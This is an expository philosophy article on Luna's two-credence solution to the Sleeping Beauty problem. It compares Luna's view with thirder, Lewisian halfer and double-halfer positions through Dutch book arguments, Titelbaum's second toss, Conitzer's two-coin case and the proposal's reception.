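A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The encyclopedia entry *Dutch Book Arguments* states the premise that connects such bets to belief: a person with a credence of q in a proposition will accept a bet on or against it at the corresponding odds.

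Suppose a bookmaker visits Beauty at every awakening. She buys a ticket for 1/2 that pays 1 if the coin landed heads, and sells the bookmaker a ticket for 1/3 that pays 1 if she is in a heads-awakening. Both prices match the credences Luna recommends. If the coin landed heads, the two payouts cancel, and if it landed tails, neither ticket pays, so she loses the 1/6 difference between the prices at every awakening.

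Luna responds in a footnote that Peter Lewis considers a Dutch book argument for (PE) and convincingly rejects its application to Beauty. According to Luna, Lewis also denies that Beauty's betting odds should reflect her credence. Bradley and Leitgeb defend the same separation of betting odds from credence at more length in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*.

They were replying to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, who had used a Dutch book against halfers. Beauty bets £15 on tails on Sunday and £10 on heads at each awakening, all at even odds. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10. If it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice. She loses £5 overall in both cases, and Hitchcock concluded that her waking credence in heads should be 1/3.

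Bradley and Leitgeb accept the arithmetic but not the conclusion. In one of their examples, someone offers you an even bet on heads after a fair coin has landed. If the coin landed tails, the money is real, but if it landed heads, the money is forged, and you cannot tell the difference. You should refuse the bet, since you could lose real money but win only forged money, even though your credence in heads should still be 1/2.

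Another example is closer to Beauty's situation. If the coin lands tails, you receive two real offers of an even bet on heads. If it lands heads, you receive one real offer and hallucinate the other. An offer is equally likely to be the first on tails, the second on tails, the real one on heads or the hallucination. With a stake of s, accepting is worth −s, −s, s and 0 in these cases, an average loss of s/4. Again you should refuse, although your credence in heads is 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that odds and credences can differ when the size or existence of a bet depends on the event you are betting on and you cannot tell which bet you have. In Beauty's case, a Tuesday bet on heads exists only if the coin lands tails, so she would lose it.

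This gives Beauty a reason to refuse the Heads ticket. As with the repeated bets Barlow considers, she loses twice if the coin lands tails, so her break-even price is 1/3 even if her credence in Heads is 1/2. If she refuses to pay more than that, the bookmaker cannot sell her the losing pair.

The bookmaker could try to avoid the dependence on the toss by offering the pair only on Monday, but the offer would then give Beauty information, as Barlow notes about single bets. If she knew the schedule, she could infer from the offer that today is Monday, and on Luna's view her credence in H-awakening would rise to 1/2. Both tickets would then cost the same, and she would lose nothing.

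Even so, Bradley and Leitgeb's explanation does not fully fit the pair of credences. Hitchcock's Dutch book works because tails produces an extra losing bet, whereas Beauty loses 1/6 on each pair of tickets, however many pairs she trades. If she holds a ticket on H-awakening and the bookmaker offers to exchange it for one on Heads for a small fee, she should refuse, because the tickets pay the same in every case she considers possible. Yet people normally prefer a prize that depends on the proposition they consider more likely.

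A second ticket on H-awakening, like a second ticket on Heads, exists only if the coin landed tails. If this makes Beauty's odds differ from her credence in Heads, it should also make them differ from her credence in H-awakening, so it cannot explain why one credence should be 1/2 and the other 1/3.

Luna's distinction between repeating a question and asking a new one suggests an explanation. On that basis, the bookmaker might settle the Heads ticket only once per game but the H-awakening ticket at every awakening. Beauty's total results under the two arrangements would be:

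| How the bookmaker settles the tickets | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both at every awakening | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Heads once per game, H-awakening at every awakening | −1/6 | +1/6 |

Under the second arrangement, Beauty breaks even on average and both prices are fair. But on Sunday a halfer and a thirder would calculate the same fair prices, so the arrangement does not favour Luna's account of what Beauty should believe when she wakes.

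*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* instead rejects the separation of odds from credences, and argues that being open to a Dutch book does not make Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer. That defence would be harder to extend to Luna's pair of tickets, because Beauty has both in front of her and can work out the loss of 1/6. Hitchcock's Dutch book, by contrast, combines bets made at different times, some of which she may have forgotten.

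## How the view differs from its rivals, and how it was received

Luna agrees with the double halfers about Heads and with the thirders about H-awakening. Defenders of the rival positions normally accept (PE), so each of them assigns a single credence to both propositions.

| Position | Proposition | On waking | After learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | Heads and H-awakening | 1/3 | 1/2 |
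| Lewisian halfer | Heads and H-awakening | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | Heads and H-awakening | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Luna | Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Luna | H-awakening | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Once Beauty knows that it is Monday, only the Lewisian halfer disagrees with the others about her credence in Heads. Conitzer mentions a problem with the Lewisian position that Draper and Pust pointed out in 2008. On that position, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 on Sunday and 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. She would therefore sell a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads for a price of 1/2 on Sunday, then buy it back for 2/3 on Monday, losing 1/6 however the coin landed. Luna's Beauty has a credence of 1/2 at both times, so nobody can exploit her in this way.

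### How Luna reads "heads"

Luna's figures depend on a rule for interpreting "the coin landed heads". On its own, the sentence is about the Sunday toss. But Luna holds that when Beauty combines it with "it is Monday" or "it is Tuesday", it must mean "I am in a heads-awakening". Her credence in "the coin landed heads and today is Monday" is therefore 1/3. If the experimenters tell her that it is Monday, conditionalization raises her credence that she is in a heads-awakening to 1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2.

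Luna supports the rule by pointing out that the contradictory values for heads given Monday disappear if "heads" has a probability of 1/3 in the calculation. That makes the rule consistent, but gives little reason to think it captures what Beauty means. Someone who says "the coin landed heads, and today is Monday" still seems to be talking about the coin.

If "heads" means H-awakening, Luna rejects only the last step of Elga's argument, the move from H-awakening to Heads. If "heads" refers to the toss, Luna objects to an earlier step. Elga moved the toss to Monday night to argue that heads and tails are equally likely given that it is Monday. In that version, when Beauty learns that it is Monday, heads and tails are two possible futures for her. In the original game, they are also two kinds of awakening that she might already be in, so Luna doubts that the result carries over.

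Burock has a similar objection. In the Monday-night version, when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she also learns that nobody has tossed the coin yet, which she cannot learn in the original game. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* tries to remove this extra information with a third version, in which the experimenters toss on Sunday but use the result only to decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday. The paper calculates a probability of 2/3 for heads given Monday, but it starts from the Lewisian halfer's figures of 1/2 for heads-and-Monday and 1/4 for tails-and-Monday, so the calculation gives thirders no reason to change their view.

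Luna, who gives the same figure, does not need to dispute Elga's claim that a Beauty who knows it is Monday should have a credence of 1/2 in Heads. They disagree about whether one can infer from that 1/2 what her credence in Heads was when she woke.

Luna thinks David Lewis made the same mistake as Elga, but in the other direction. Elga transfers the 1/3 for H-awakening to Heads, and Lewis transfers the 1/2 for Heads to H-awakening. Lewis's Beauty then has a credence of 3/4 that it is Monday, and learning that it is Monday multiplies her credence in Heads by 4/3. Luna thinks that learning this should multiply her credence in H-awakening by 3/2 and leave her credence in Heads unchanged.

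Luna also applies the rule to a 2016 model by Jessi Cisewski and four colleagues. In their model, Beauty updates on the fact that in at least one of her awakenings she has, at a certain time of day, exactly the total evidence she has now. Tails gives that evidence two chances to occur instead of one. They prove that Beauty can keep a credence of 1/2 in heads only if, after tails, everything she knows at that time on Monday, including her aches and pains, recurs on Tuesday. Luna accepts the theorem but takes "heads" in it to mean H-awakening, so it no longer counts against a credence of 1/2 in Heads.

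The model poses a difficulty because it avoids self-locating propositions. Luna replies that Beauty can identify the evidence and the time only as "my current total evidence" and "now". If that is enough to trigger the rule, it is hard to see what she could learn while awake that would still bear on Heads as a proposition about the toss.

### Extreme Sleeping Beauty

Bostrom designed a more extreme game to test Elga's and Lewis's arguments. If the coin lands tails, the experimenters wake Beauty on a million more days, erasing her memory each time. Luna uses a variable, k, for the number of tails-awakenings instead of an exact figure.

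Elga's reasoning makes all k + 1 possible awakenings equally likely, which gives heads a probability of 1/(k + 1). If k is a million, Beauty should be almost certain on waking that a fair coin landed tails. Lewis's reasoning avoids that result but leads to a different one when she learns that it is Monday:

- P(Monday) = 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/k) = (k + 1)/2k.
- P(Heads | Monday) = 1/2 ÷ (k + 1)/2k = k/(k + 1).

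In the ordinary game, Beauty wakes twice if the coin lands tails, and Lewis's halfer view gives her a credence of 2/3 in heads once she learns that it is Monday. If she instead wakes a million times after tails, that credence rises to about 0.999999. Luna finds this incredible, because over many games only about half of Beauty's Monday awakenings would follow heads.

With "heads" read as H-awakening, the calculation becomes:

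- P(Monday) = 2/(k + 1).
- P(H-awakening) = 1/(k + 1).
- P(H-awakening | Monday) = 1/(k + 1) ÷ 2/(k + 1) = 1/2.

The answer is 1/2 however large k is. A thirder does the same calculation and gets the same answer, so this part of the case favours Luna only over Lewis. Luna's advantage over the thirder is that Beauty's credence in Heads on waking also stays at 1/2, which fits the intuition that scheduling more awakenings should not make her doubt a fair coin.

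But the larger k is, the stranger Luna's pair of credences becomes. With a million tails-awakenings, Beauty is 1/2 confident that the coin landed heads and 99.9999% confident that she is in a tails-awakening, although she knows that both cannot be true. In the ordinary game, the gap between 1/2 and 1/3 is small enough to seem like a difference of perspective. Luna takes the extreme game as evidence that (PE) fails, but a defender of (PE) can use it to show how strange the consequences of giving up the principle are.

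### Titelbaum's second toss

Luna's Beauty has the same credences in Heads as a double halfer, but Luna rejects the label because double halfers usually combine centred and uncentred propositions in the same calculation. Mikaël Cozic, for example, had to replace conditionalization with the rule of imaging. For Luna, conditionalization needs no replacement because "heads given Monday" has no meaning when "heads" refers to the toss.

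The difference matters in a case that Michael Titelbaum published in 2012 as an embarrassment for double halfers. The experimenters toss the coin on Monday night to decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday. They toss it again on Tuesday night, but nothing depends on the result. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that *today's* toss will land heads?

It seems that Beauty's credence that today's toss lands heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair whichever day it is. But a double halfer already has a credence of 1/2 that today is Monday and the toss lands heads, because if the Monday toss lands heads and Beauty is awake, today must be Monday. Any credence that today is Tuesday and the Tuesday toss lands heads is added to that 1/2. If she divides her credence that the Monday toss lands tails equally between the two days, the total is 1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 5/8.

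Luna avoids this by reading the first possibility as "I am in a heads-awakening", with a credence of 1/3. The second has a credence of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the total is 1/2. The positions compare as follows:

| Position | Monday toss lands heads | Tuesday toss lands heads | Today's toss lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Luna | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

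Luna's figures are the ones most people would want for three tosses of a fair coin. To get them, Luna has to give the Monday toss a credence of 1/2 when it is considered alone and 1/3 when it is part of the sum for today's toss.

A thirder would use the same sum, 1/3 + 1/6. Luna agrees with the thirder about every proposition that combines the toss with Beauty's place in the game. Both give 1/3 to "tails and Monday" and 2/3 to "heads or Tuesday". But they disagree about combinations of the toss with other uncentred facts. If there was an independent 1/2 chance of rain on Sunday, Luna's credence in "the coin landed heads and it rained on Sunday" is 1/4, and the thirder's is 1/6.

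The boundary between the two kinds of combination is hard to defend. Beauty is certain that today is Monday or Tuesday, so adding "and today is Monday or Tuesday" to "the coin landed heads" should not change her credence. But the added clause is self-locating, so under Luna's rule her credence falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

### Pust's defence of the double halfers

In *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* (2023), Pust defends the double halfers against Titelbaum. He accepts that halfers must be more than 1/2 confident in heads for today's toss, but argues that thirders have a problem too. His argument concerns direct inference, the practice of setting a credence equal to a known objective chance when one has no overriding evidence. Ackermans sets out this defence and answers it in *A double-halfer embarrassment* (2025).

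One direct inference is short. Today's toss is a toss of a fair coin on a day when Beauty is awake, so her credence that it lands heads should be 1/2. The other divides the experiment into three scenarios, according to what happens on the days when she is awake:

| Scenario | Chance | Credence that today's toss lands heads, given the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| There is one toss, and it lands heads | 1/2 | 1 |
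| One toss lands heads and another lands tails | 1/4 | More than 0 |
| No toss lands heads | 1/4 | 0 |

The law of total probability then gives a credence above 1/2. Pust concludes from the conflict that Beauty has overriding evidence in both cases, so neither inference can support the thirder or halfer position.

Ackermans replies that only one inference has to be wrong. The first scenario occurs exactly when the Monday toss lands heads, so giving it a credence of 1/2 amounts to assuming that halfers are right. Waking also gives Beauty evidence against heads on the Monday toss, according to Ackermans's lucid-dream argument. A thirder can therefore reject the longer inference and keep the short one. A double halfer has to keep the longer inference and reject the short one, and have a credence above 1/2 that a fair coin in her hand is about to land heads.

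Pust has argued elsewhere that nobody can conditionalize on information about what day it is now. Ackermans answers that Beauty does not have to make such an update, and that it is enough to compare what a rational person should believe with and without the information.

This reply works against double halfers who accept the longer calculation. Luna's rule changes that calculation because "today's toss" is self-locating. Each of the three scenarios then has a credence of 1/3, so the total is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) + 0 = 1/2. Luna keeps the short inference, but only by using the thirder's credences again.

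### How should Beauty update Heads?

Luna's rule covers how Beauty should read a sentence that combines the toss with the day, but not, in general, how learning about her place in the game should affect her credence in an uncentred proposition. An example Conitzer devised against the Halfer Rule shows why the omission matters.

The experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both days. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she cannot tell the coins apart and does not remember Monday. Suppose she sees heads. How confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

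Conitzer thinks the answer is clearly 1/2, since seeing how one fair coin landed is no evidence about whether the other matches it. Under the Halfer Rule, however, if Beauty sees heads, she eliminates only the possibility that both coins landed tails. Three equally likely possibilities remain, and the coins match in one of them, so her credence is 1/3. If she sees tails, it is also 1/3. She therefore knows on Sunday that her credence will fall to 1/3 whatever she sees, and that it will return to 1/2 when the experimenters tell her the day, whichever it is. A thirder avoids this by counting awakenings. Beauty sees heads in four of the possible awakenings, and the coins match in two of those, so her credence stays at 1/2.

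Luna's article gives no rule that settles this case. Its test for a "special" toss suggests 1/2, because today's coin is equally likely to show heads whether or not the coins match. But that test uses the self-locating fact that *today's* coin landed heads. If Beauty may use only the uncentred content of that fact, that at least one coin landed heads, the Halfer Rule applies again and gives 1/3.

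Conitzer suggests that a halfer could treat the present awakening as a random choice from those that actually occur. This gives a credence of 1/2 that the coins match, but the credence falls to 1/3 if the experimenters wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed heads, even though she sees the same thing when she wakes. The thirder's answer is 1/2 in both versions. In the second version, Luna could give 1/3 to "the coins match" and 1/2 to "I am in an awakening in which the coins match", but would still have to explain why the first credence depends on what happens on days when the coin lands tails.

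In the original game, Luna says that Beauty's credence in Heads stays at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. If she learns that it is Tuesday, she knows the coin landed tails, so her credence falls to 0. Learning the day can therefore lower her credence in Heads but never raise it, and she knows this before she learns the day. Thirders and Lewisian halfers avoid this problem because their credence in Heads rises on learning that it is Monday by enough to balance the fall on learning that it is Tuesday. The Lewisian halfer gives Monday a probability of 3/4 and Heads a credence of 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, so the average is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2.

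Double halfers face the same difficulty. Luna could reject the averaging because it multiplies a credence about the day by one about the toss. But Beauty can see without averaging that her credence can change in only one direction.

### Citations and responses

Luna's proposal has attracted little direct discussion. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists four citations of the article. Of the works discussed here, only Burock's paper argues with Luna directly, in a footnote on the frequency calculation. Burock also quotes Luna as evidence that thirders are ahead in the debate. The quotation includes the credence of 1/3 in being in a heads-awakening, but stops before Luna says that Beauty should still have a credence of 1/2 in the coin having landed heads.

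Piva and Ruffolo's *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) starts from an idea similar to Luna's, but cites Luna only in a list of earlier work, without discussing the proposal. It traces the halfer and thirder answers to different sample spaces. The halfer's space contains whole histories, such as "awake on Monday but not on Tuesday", while the thirder's contains pairs of a coin result and a day.

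Piva and Ruffolo choose between them by introducing Grumpy, who waits by a telephone on both days and, on Tuesday, doesn't remember Monday. Beauty calls him whenever she is awake. A call rules out the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, as waking does for Ackermans's dreaming Beauty, so his credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Piva and Ruffolo argue that Beauty, who has the same information, should agree with him.

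They do not direct this argument at Luna, but it is relevant to his view. Luna says that an outsider who knows only that Beauty is now awake in the game should also have credences of 1/2 in Heads and 1/3 in H-awakening. Yet Grumpy is twice as likely to get a call on a given day if the coin landed tails. By Luna's own test, this makes the toss special for Grumpy. Luna would have to reply that a call *today* changes only Grumpy's credence about the awakening.

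Piva and Ruffolo criticise the idea that the question is ambiguous, but only as Groisman presents it with his ball machine. They point out that Groisman's two questions belong to sample spaces unlike the one in Beauty's game. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* also discusses Groisman, and argues that Beauty's question is closer to putting a green ball in the box than to taking one out. Neither criticism addresses Luna's argument about (PE).

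Two users of The Philosophy Forum received Luna's solution more warmly in the thread *Sleeping Beauty Problem*. The user fdrake introduced the paper as a way to dissolve the paradox, and Pierre-Normand quoted its conclusion with approval. Pierre-Normand also applied the idea to a ten-sided die, with ten awakenings if it lands on 10 and one otherwise. The probability of a 10 is 1/10 per run of the experiment and 10/19 per awakening.

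Pierre-Normand thinks Beauty can choose which credence to use according to her purpose, such as winning the most bets or being right about the most runs. Luna makes the stronger claim that Beauty should have both credences at once, whatever her purpose.
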